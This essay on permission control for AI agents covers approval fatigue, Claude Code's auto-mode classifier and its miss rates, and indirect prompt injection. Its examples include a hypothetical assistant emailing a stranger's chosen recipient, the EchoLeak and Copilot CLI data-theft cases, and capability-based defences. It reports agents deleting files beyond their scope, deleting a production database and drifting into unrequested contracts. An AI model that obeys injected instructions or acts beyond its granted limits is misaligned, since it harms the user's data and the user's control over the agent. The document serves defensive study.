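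The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. Both allowed 110 commands. If a person had also reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the block rate would have been only about half a percentage point higher than with auto mode alone.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start, so fatigue may not explain all of it.

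Because people and auto mode judged the same commands, the study is strong evidence that people who click through prompts routinely catch very little. It is weaker evidence about how people protect their own work, since the testers had no projects or passwords of their own at stake. Some may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

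The study measured only how often approvers refused dangerous commands, so an approver that refused every command would have scored 100%. The comparison also needs figures for safe commands, which Anthropic measured separately and only for auto mode. The dangerous commands were obvious, and an automatic approver should catch those more easily than an action whose danger depends on what the user meant.

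Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

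### How the automatic approver works

Auto mode is one of several permission modes in Claude Code. They differ in what the agent may do without asking:

| Mode | What Claude Code does without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reads files; asks before most edits, shell commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | Explores and writes a plan, but normally does not edit the source until the user approves it |
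| Auto | Runs whatever the user's rules and the automatic approver allow |
| Don't ask | Runs only actions that need no approval or that have it in advance, and refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Runs nearly everything |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview in March. In August it became the default on most individual and team plans, and Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. For each action, the system works through a fixed order:

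1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to a second language model called the classifier.
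4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Like Chrome's User Alignment Critic, it doesn't process web pages directly, and it doesn't receive the contents of files either. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore lacks some useful context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

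The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the same information in the second stage before deciding. Its rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or affect other people's work. The user's approval can lift many blocks, but only if it names the specific danger. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

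After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In an unattended run, there is usually no one to prompt, so the blocked action doesn't happen.

According to error rates Anthropic published in March, adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks but let more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process 0.4%. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the full process 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the full process missed 5.7%.

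Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the classifier has since changed. Apollo Research, a safety company, later tested it with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A stronger model may not solve this, because the user's words often don't make clear whether they consented.

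### When nobody has stated the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness by giving 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, each with its own automatic approver. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own files.

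The approvers let through 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating for instance whose files the agent could delete, and had the approvers judge the same actions again:

| Approver | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
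|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's miss rates rest on only 24 actions, and its approver decided some of them differently the second time, so the 67% differs from the 54% in the original run.)

Switching to stronger models did not reliably help. For these tasks, having the user state the limits in one more sentence was more effective than using a better approver. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside them.

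The result is compatible with the 89% from Anthropic's experiment because the commands there were obviously dangerous, whereas the limits in this benchmark are deliberately unclear. Real requests probably fall somewhere between the two. The researchers also took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, unlike some that a hurried user would write.

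Stating the limits was not always enough. Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, generally because the damage seemed small or reversible. If Ben says the assistant may delete only his own files, that limit should hold even when the expected damage is low.

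Users can state limits in conversation with Claude Code too, and the classifier will block actions that violate them. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when the system shortens a long conversation and drops the message containing it. A "deny" rule in the settings does not have this problem.

### Whether to replace the prompts

The evidence for replacing most prompts with an automatic approver is strong when the alternative is a person who approves nearly everything, or a session with no checks. An automatic approver is not subject to fatigue, and using one can let people save their attention for the few decisions that deserve it. In Claude Code, a user can combine automatic approval with prompts by writing an "ask" rule for a particular kind of action, which produces a prompt even in auto mode.

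The comparison is different for someone who reads each command. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for such users and said it was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users can also draw on knowledge they never typed, but only if they read the prompt. Ben knows which supplier he is quarrelling with and which folder belongs to his accountant, while the approver has only his messages and the proposed action.

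Michael and Roesner argue that commercial agents often make people choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they can hardly inspect or control. Of the 21 published permission systems they reviewed, 12 enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement. They would like products to adopt more of these methods. The methods don't depend on users staying attentive to every prompt or on a reliable classifier, but someone would still have to write good rules.

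It is also unclear who is responsible when the approver misses a harmful action. When Ben approves an action manually, there is a record that he clicked "yes". In auto mode, Anthropic supplies the agent, the approver and the standard rules, and it has made this mode the default. But Anthropic states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells users to review sensitive operations themselves. Ben could therefore bear the loss from a decision he didn't make and may not have known about.

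Going back to manual prompts would not make this much fairer. If people miss six out of seven dangerous commands, clicking "approve" is a poor reason to blame them, and the company that designed the prompt could have predicted the result. It would be more reasonable to hold each party responsible for what it controls. Ben would answer for the limits he set and the actions he chose to review, and the vendor would answer when its approver failed to apply its own rules. That would require a record of what the agent did and why the system allowed it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

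### Choosing as consent

Some permissions need no separate prompt because the user has already indicated what the program may use. If Ben clicks "Attach" in his mail program and picks an invoice, he wants the program to read that file, so asking "Allow access to this invoice?" would add nothing. This is called consent by designation, because selecting something also grants access to it.

In 2012, Roesner and colleagues developed user-driven access control, which Felt and colleagues describe as building permissions into actions that users already take. For instance, a photo app could contain a camera button that belongs to the operating system. Pressing it would take the picture and give the app access to the camera for that purpose. The app couldn't press the button itself or disguise it as something else.

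The file panel on a Mac works in a similar way:

1. The app asks macOS to show an Open panel.
2. macOS draws the panel and lists the files, without giving the app access to them.
3. The user picks a file or folder, or cancels.
4. macOS gives the app access to that item.

The panel nearly meets every condition for informed approval. Ben sees the request because he makes the choice himself. He knows which file he has picked, and he can cancel. The choice is also part of his task, so it doesn't interrupt him.

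One weakness is that the user may not know how long the access lasts. *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access* discusses a finding by the Mac writer Howard Oakley that when a user picks a protected folder such as Documents in a panel, the app can keep its access indefinitely, even while the privacy settings show it as blocked. Removing the access took a command in Terminal and a restart, and one reader found that even this did not work. The user's original choice may have been informed, but if they check the settings a year later, they will wrongly conclude that the app has no access.

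With agents, consent by designation works best when the user is present and knows what the task involves. Ben can drag an invoice into a chat and ask for a summary, or click a button to let the agent read the current browser tab. When he first sets up the agent, he can also choose the invoices folder as the place it may save files and pick Alice from his address book as the person it may write to.

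When a user picks a file in a macOS file panel, they give the agent access to that file but don't approve everything the agent might do with it. A user who picks an invoice for the agent to summarize has not agreed to let the agent email it to someone. The agent also must not be able to control the panel. If it can move the pointer, it might pick a file itself, and unless macOS can tell the agent's clicks from the user's, the agent would be approving its own request.

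Designation does not help when the agent discovers what it needs during the task, for example when the supplier sends a link instead of an attachment.

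## When instructions arrive in content the agent reads

Suppose Ben's assistant starts its run and finds an email from a stranger. The email looks like an ordinary invoice, but it includes an instruction to send the morning's summary to Bob, whom Ben has never heard of, as well as to Alice. The assistant treats the instruction as part of its job and sends the summary to both.

No access check failed:

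| What the assistant did | Rule that allowed it |
|---|---|
| Read the stranger's email | The assistant may read new mail |
| Filed the attachment | The assistant may create files in the invoices folder |
| Looked up the supplier's prices | The assistant may view the supplier's site |
| Sent the summary to Alice and Bob | Ben's account may send mail |

Ben meant the assistant to write only to Alice, but his mail server has no record of that limit and accepts any message from his account. Every rule worked as written, yet someone with no rights on the laptop decided where Ben's summary went. Indirect prompt injection is therefore a failure of access control as well as a weakness of language models.

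### Three assumptions that fail

The permission models described so far assume that a request comes from the principal whose rights the system checks, that a program's purpose stays the same after the user grants it permission, and that reading is safer than acting. All three assumptions are reasonable for ordinary software.

When the assistant asks to send a message, the mail server can check whose account the assistant is using. On Tuesday the server correctly identified Ben's account, but it could not detect that the idea of writing to Bob came from a stranger's email. The assistant was acting as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Stronger passwords or signed requests would not help, because they would only make it more certain that the message came from Ben's assistant.

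An agent's purpose can also drift while it works. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. No attacker is involved in that example, but an attacker can deliberately expand an agent's task in the same way by sending an email.

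Agents would be much less useful if their purpose were fixed at the start. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of one GitLab issue, and the agent also summarises a second issue because the first depends on it. The agent's task changed because of what it read, and the user is probably glad. Whether such a change is harmful depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it alters the task.

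Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load code while they run. Web pages do so constantly, but a site's owner chooses which scripts to include, and the browser can check that a script has not changed since the owner approved it. Agents take in outside instructions just as routinely, for instance from the add-on "skills" that users install, but a user who gives an agent a vague task has not chosen which later instructions may fill in the details.

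Many permission systems also treat reading as safer than acting. Claude Code's manual mode mostly lets the agent read files without asking, and Chrome's agent can read some sites that it isn't allowed to change. This makes sense if the main danger is damage to whatever the program opens. But the stranger's email changed what the assistant did next without damaging Ben's inbox.

Reading can also expose information in ways that a later check can't repair. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent sends, but the agent has still read sensitive records, which could leave through any other permitted route.

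### Evidence and authority

Under Zhou and Zhang's distinction between influencing a decision and authorising it, a source can be good evidence on one question and have no authority over another. Giving every source a trust level and letting the agent follow only trusted ones would miss this distinction. In their example, a user allows an assistant to send a report to a partner, and a trusted directory identifies that partner as Alice. A document the assistant retrieves contains an instruction to copy Bob too. The directory helps the assistant carry out the user's decision, whereas following the document's instruction would replace that decision.

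Ben's sources could have these roles:

| Source | What it may settle | What it may not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Address book | Which address is Alice's | Whether Bob gets the summary |
| Supplier's website | Today's price | Whether to place an order |
| A stranger's invoice | The amount the stranger is asking for | Whether Ben owes it, or who hears about it |

A single trust score would get some of these cases wrong. Ben trusts his address book completely, but Bob's entry in it would not make Bob a recipient. The stranger's invoice deserves very little trust, but it is the best available evidence of what the stranger is charging.

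Zhou and Zhang therefore separate decisions made within an existing grant of permissions, which require suitable evidence, from decisions that expand the grant, which require someone entitled to change it.

This distinction is still needed when the system restricts the form of a source's answer. Suppose a workflow asks a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release outside the company and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer leaves no room for hidden instructions, but it still determines whether the draft leaves the company. The system has to check that the source is entitled to give that answer.

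A user can authorize an agent in advance to follow certain instructions in the content it reads. Zhou and Zhang mention a workflow that accepts instructions from a manager's task list, within a fixed set of actions. Ben could similarly let Alice request any invoice in the folder. The assistant could then send her an invoice when she emails to ask for it, provided that something reliable confirms the email is hers. Her email would not authorize the assistant to send the invoice to Bob.

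These limits also have to reach the component that enforces them. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an assistant to send summary S to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. But the credential that the system issues says only that its holder may send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and has no way to enforce the limits on content and recipient. To rule this out, they require that

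α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen, and α translates these effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls must not allow anything the user did not approve.

Ben's policy permits sending one summary to one person, but his mail account can send anything to anyone. His setup therefore broke the condition before the stranger's email arrived, and he could have found this out without an attack. Controls stricter than the policy satisfy the condition, though they may block some useful work.

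Checking the condition requires an accurate account of what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang suggest that every tool come with an effect contract, which lists the resources the tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. An incomplete contract could let an unauthorised effect through, so the contract would need updating whenever the tool's behaviour changed.

### Limits on combinations of permissions

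Few existing products record which decisions each source may make. A cruder approach is to stop an agent from having certain permissions at the same time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

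An attacker needs all three conditions. Untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the model, private data gives the attacker something worth stealing, and an outward route lets the data leave. The outward route is hard to remove completely, because any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks.

One tool can supply all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private repositories, and publish proposed changes to code. More often, users create the combination by connecting tools from different companies, and no company can foresee what the others' tools allow.

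Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's conditions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. Its actions need approval from a person or another reliable check. A new session here means one that starts with an empty context, but instructions saved in the agent's memory may carry over.

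Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes an agent makes. If a stranger's email led Ben's assistant to overwrite old invoices, Meta's rule would cover it, but Willison's conditions would not because no data would leave the laptop.

### Applying the rules to the morning assistant

Ben's assistant has all three properties, and removing any of them has a cost:

| Property | Where the morning run has it | How to remove it | What Ben loses |
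|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Mail from strangers; customer reviews on the supplier's site | Read only known suppliers' mail and use a price list without reviews | Invoices from new suppliers |
| Private data | Inbox, invoices, supplier account | Keep all of it from the assistant | The whole job |
| Sending or changing | Outgoing mail, web requests, files | Leave a draft for Ben to check | The summary waits until he is awake |

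Filtering by sender is weaker than it looks, since a known supplier can forward a stranger's text or lose control of its mail account.

Ben has a better option, based on Meta's example of an email agent. Meta counts the third property as under control if the agent can send new messages only to trusted recipients. Ben could use a mail tool that can send only to Alice's address, limit web access to pages that show the supplier's prices, and let the assistant create files but not change existing ones. The tools and the operating system would have to enforce these limits, because another instruction can override a limit that exists only in the assistant's instructions.

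With this arrangement, Bob gets nothing and nobody has to wake Ben. But the stranger's email can still influence the summary Alice reads, and she might pay a false amount that appears in it. Meta states that its rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's response, which it lists among the less serious results of injection. It may still be serious for a business whose accountant acts on the response.

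Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. It might start with open access to the internet and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Ben's assistant could compare prices across the web first, then read his mail with only the fixed route to Alice open. Once it had read his mail, it could not safely go back to the web.

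### Whether useful agents need all three

Many people want an assistant because it combines these properties. An agent that answers customers has to read messages from strangers, look up orders and send replies. Meta concedes that some of the most sought-after uses will not fit the rule cleanly. Ben's seven o'clock run matches its example of a background process in which asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

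Anthropic's test with hired testers showed that human approval is also a weaker fallback than the rule implies. Meta itself mentions users who blindly confirm warnings.

A strict ban would indeed rule out valuable products, but developers can restrict each property without removing it. Ben's assistant needs to be able to send mail, but not to every address. Many routine jobs have a fixed recipient, folder or website, and the agent loses little usefulness when limited to it.

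The customer-service agent is harder to restrict. It has to reply to the same stranger whose message may contain the injection, so a list of trusted recipients doesn't help. Its owner can limit it to one customer's records at a time, have a person check unusual replies, or use a system that tracks where data came from, such as CaMeL or Fides.

The rule also permits some dangerous agents. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but nothing in the published account suggests that it had read hostile text. It could therefore have deleted the database while complying with the Rule of Two. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

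### Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot CLI

Willison lists 14 products and services in which researchers demonstrated this kind of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. One of the three was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's mail and files.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. An email from outside an organisation could cause Copilot to leak information from the recipient's mail and files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot had permission to read whatever its user could read, including new mail from strangers, and the page that displayed its answers had permission to contact certain web addresses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

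Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases on Willison's list, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Such a fix removes one of the three conditions from one product, but the model can still follow instructions in what it reads, so the weakness can reappear when someone connects a new tool.

In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported a similar result with GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researchers asked the agent to read a single web page in autopilot mode, which carries out steps without asking. Within 28 seconds, the contents of a file of the kind that holds production passwords and keys had reached a server the researchers controlled. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the computer.

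The agent ran with the developer's permissions, so it could read the file, and because it was in autopilot, no approval prompt appeared. The remaining protection was the model's resistance to the attack, which varied: one model complied in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. With model selection set to "Auto", the user neither chose nor saw which model was in use, so two developers with identical permissions could have had very different protection.

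GitHub declined to treat the reported behavior as a vulnerability. According to Heaton, it told The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. The argument has some merit, because the attack did not breach any operating-system boundary and a user who turns on autopilot gives up the chance to refuse individual steps.

But coding agents routinely read web pages, and users can't recognise a hostile page before the agent has opened it. Asking an agent to read a page also doesn't mean asking it to obey the page. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the user accepted the page as evidence, but GitHub's position makes the user responsible for what happens when the agent treats it as authority. OpenAI's guide places more responsibility on system designers, who should prevent untrusted content from authorising consequential actions on its own.

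Heaton concludes that users have to protect themselves. He advises developers to keep production passwords off their own machines, give the agent separate credentials with fewer rights, and avoid autopilot for material they did not write. He also cites Tailscale, a maker of private-network software, which warned that OpenAI's Codex Cloud could by default reach nearly everything on a network connected to it. Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own identity on the network, with its own rules.

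### How often injections succeed

Attack success rates vary widely with the model, the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

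These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 0.5% per attempt, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however, as figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show. VentureBeat reported them from Anthropic's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's safety tests:

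| Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Control of a graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Control of a graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Control of a graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

If the attempts had been independent, a rate of 17.8% would have grown to 78.6% after about eight tries. The rate was still only 78.6% after 200, which suggests that some attacks or scenarios were much harder than others. A single average hides that variation. The safeguards helped, but attackers with enough attempts still succeeded more often than not. The two settings also differ so much that a good result for coding is weak evidence about an agent that operates a screen.

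Anthropic has since released several stronger models. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites an attack success rate of 0.41% from the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attackers could adapt their methods and had 200 attempts per scenario.

Other results from the same card are mixed. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, its results fell between those of the earlier models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card disclosed this inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline. It found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation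 for GPT-5.5.

These accounts are compatible because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another, so a record score on a single benchmark is weak evidence of general progress.

Outside testing has become more regular. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan competition that had run six times by August 2026 with help from government institutes and major AI developers. Its scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as leaked data, destroyed files and unintended payments. The organisers of the competition with 272,000 attempts gave each developer the attacks on its own models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but tests that use familiar attacks may then overstate how well later models resist new ones.

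### Whether training can solve the problem

Developers train models to recognise and ignore hostile instructions, and the falling rates in some tests suggest that this helps. But a trained model, like any monitor that is only usually right, still lets some attacks through. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast such defences with a processor protection that marks parts of memory as data, which the processor then never runs as code. They add that defences based on a model's own judgement do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

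Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which is not good enough in web security. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that the comparison is misleading. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never be fully fixable. The centre advised designers to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the harm a successful one can do.

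OpenAI took a similar position that month. In a post about its Atlas browser, it compared prompt injection to scams and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In a guide from August 2026, OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. The guide gives an example in which text in a code repository tells a coding agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent may try, but the repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent has no permission to deploy its code to production.

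Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, with new safeguards, had reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1%. The company said this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

None of the three considers training sufficient at present. They leave open how low the rate would have to fall before an agent could safely meet all three of Willison's conditions. People fall for scams too, and companies still let them read mail and pay invoices, so a very low rate might be acceptable for reversible actions. But unlike a scam that deceives one accountant and may fail on the next, a message that works on Ben's assistant may work on every other assistant running the same model.

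## Capabilities and the confused deputy

The stranger's email turned Ben's assistant into a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about a compiler that destroyed its owner's billing records. Hardy thought the problem had a general solution, and several recent systems try to apply it to AI agents.

### A compiler with two masters

In the late 1970s, the company Tymshare sold time on shared computers. One of the programs its customers could run was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, along with a file called STAT, where it recorded which language features people used, and a file called BILL, which held the billing information. The accident happened in five steps:

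1. So that the compiler could write to STAT, Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files in its own directory. The licence also covered BILL.
2. A user ran the compiler. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and this user gave the name of BILL.
3. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
4. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and opened the file.
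5. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information.

In Hardy's account, the compiler was supposed to use its own licence to write statistics and the user's rights to write debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which rights to apply. As a result, the user chose the name of the debugging file, and the compiler's licence authorized the write.

The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could have refused any output file in SYSX, but someone with proper access to that directory might want output there. It could have refused BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would have required another change to the compiler. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its own rights and the user's. That would have protected BILL, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights. The rules for opening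 a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

A stricter access-control list doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Tymshare had put the compiler on the access list for STAT but not for BILL. The bills would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file. The operating system would have allowed the write, because the compiler needs to write to STAT, and the statistics would have been lost. Least privilege limits what a confused deputy can damage, but the deputy can still misuse the rights it needs for its job.

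### Joining the name to the right

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler permanently holds a capability for STAT. Each user who runs the compiler passes it a second capability, for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, and it never handles a file name.

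| | Access-control list | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the user passes to the compiler | The name of a file | A reference to a file the user may write to |
| What decides whether the write goes ahead | The compiler's rights | The reference itself |
| What happens if the user wants to overwrite BILL | The compiler overwrites it | The user has no reference to BILL to pass |

With capabilities, nobody has to detect and refuse the bad request, because the user can't make it. The user may know that a file called BILL exists, but has no capability for it, and the name alone doesn't grant access. STAT is protected for the same reason.

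Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system that used capabilities for everything. He had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional protections sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

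### Capsicum

Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues presented in 2010, is a hybrid of the kind Hardy warned about, and it works. It adds capabilities to Unix, and the operating system FreeBSD has included it since 2012. It starts from something Unix already had. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a handle, which the program can't forge but can pass to another program. A handle is therefore close to a capability. An ordinary program, however, can always get more handles by naming more files, thanks to its ambient authority. Capsicum lets a program give that up:

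1. The program starts normally and opens the files and connections it will need.
2. It narrows each handle, for example to reading only.
3. It enters capability mode. The kernel then refuses any request that uses a system-wide name, such as a full file path or a network address. The program can't leave this mode, and neither can any program it starts.
4. It does its work through the handles it has. It may also open files inside a directory whose handle it holds, or receive handles from other programs.

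Watson's team converted tcpdump, a tool that captures and decodes network traffic. Decoding is risky because anyone can send a malformed packet that exploits a bug in the decoder. The converted tcpdump opens the capture device and then enters capability mode before reading any packets, so an attacker who takes it over gains very little. The change took a few lines of code, but it initially stopped tcpdump from looking up host names. The lookup library didn't try to open its settings file until the first lookup, and by then the kernel blocked it.

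A similar arrangement would suit part of Ben's morning run. The harness could open the invoices folder, enter capability mode and then let the assistant read the mail. An attempt to open Ben's tax file by its path would fail, even though the assistant runs under Ben's account. But Ben's Mac doesn't have Capsicum, and the assistant would have the same problem as tcpdump whenever it needed another resource partway through the run.

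### Tokens that only narrow

Handles work within one computer. Across a network, a service can instead issue a token, a piece of data that the holder presents with each request. Birgisson and colleagues introduced a type of token called a macaroon in 2014. *Vouchsafe* (2026) explains that macaroons carry a chain of restrictions, called caveats, that progressively narrow what the token allows. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add caveats, a process called attenuation, but nobody can remove them.

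The method relies on a keyed hash function H, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose a mail service with the secret key k issues a token with the identifier id, and Ben's software adds two caveats:

s₀ = H(k, id)

s₁ = H(s₀, "recipient is Alice")

s₂ = H(s₁, "before 08:00 today")

The finished token contains id, the two caveats and s₂. Its holder can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the next key. To remove the time limit, the holder would need s₁, which they can't compute from s₂. The service knows k, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with s₂ and check that the request satisfies both caveats.

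Narrowing a token doesn't affect earlier copies of it. If the assistant ever held the version with s₀, it could keep using that version to write to anyone. Ben's software therefore has to add the caveats before the assistant gets the token.

Verification is a weak point of macaroons because any service that can check one also has the secret needed to create new ones, as Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to forge one. Biscuit tokens can also carry rules written in a small logic language.

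### Testing the cure on an agent

The argument for giving agents capabilities has two premises and a conclusion:

- A deputy goes wrong because the system checks the deputy's rights instead of the requester's.
- A request that carries its own capability removes this error.
- Therefore an agent that holds only capabilities is safe.

The first premise describes many agents accurately. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states it formally. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a principal and a resource, an agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

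(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, suppose an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers. Hardy's solution fits this case well, because the agent could require the employee to supply a capability for the database.

Ben's case doesn't fit the formula. Ben started the task and may write to anyone, including Bob, so a check on his rights would pass. The stranger is the one who lacks the right, but the mail server doesn't treat the stranger as a party to the request.

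The argument fails at its second premise. Capabilities help only if the deputy uses each one for the requester who supplied it. Hardy's compiler could do that because a programmer had written one instruction for statistics and another for debugging output. The user's source code passed through the compiler but did not affect which capability each instruction used.

An agent has no such fixed instructions. Suppose Ben gives his assistant one capability for writing to Alice and another for sending payment reminders to a customer. The stranger only has to write an email that persuades the model to send the summary to the customer, and the email doesn't need to contain a capability. The mail service would accept the message because Ben issued both capabilities properly.

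*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between this problem and the older one. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and vary by chance, authority passes through a chain of people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit call. The last difference matters most here because capabilities control calls between programs, whereas the stranger's request reaches the assistant as text. Some designs restore the separation by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. CaMeL is one, although it uses "capability" to mean a label attached to data.

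Whatever an agent reads, it can still do only what its capabilities allow, separately or in combination. If none of them provides a way to reach Bob, the assistant can't write to him, however persuasive the email is.

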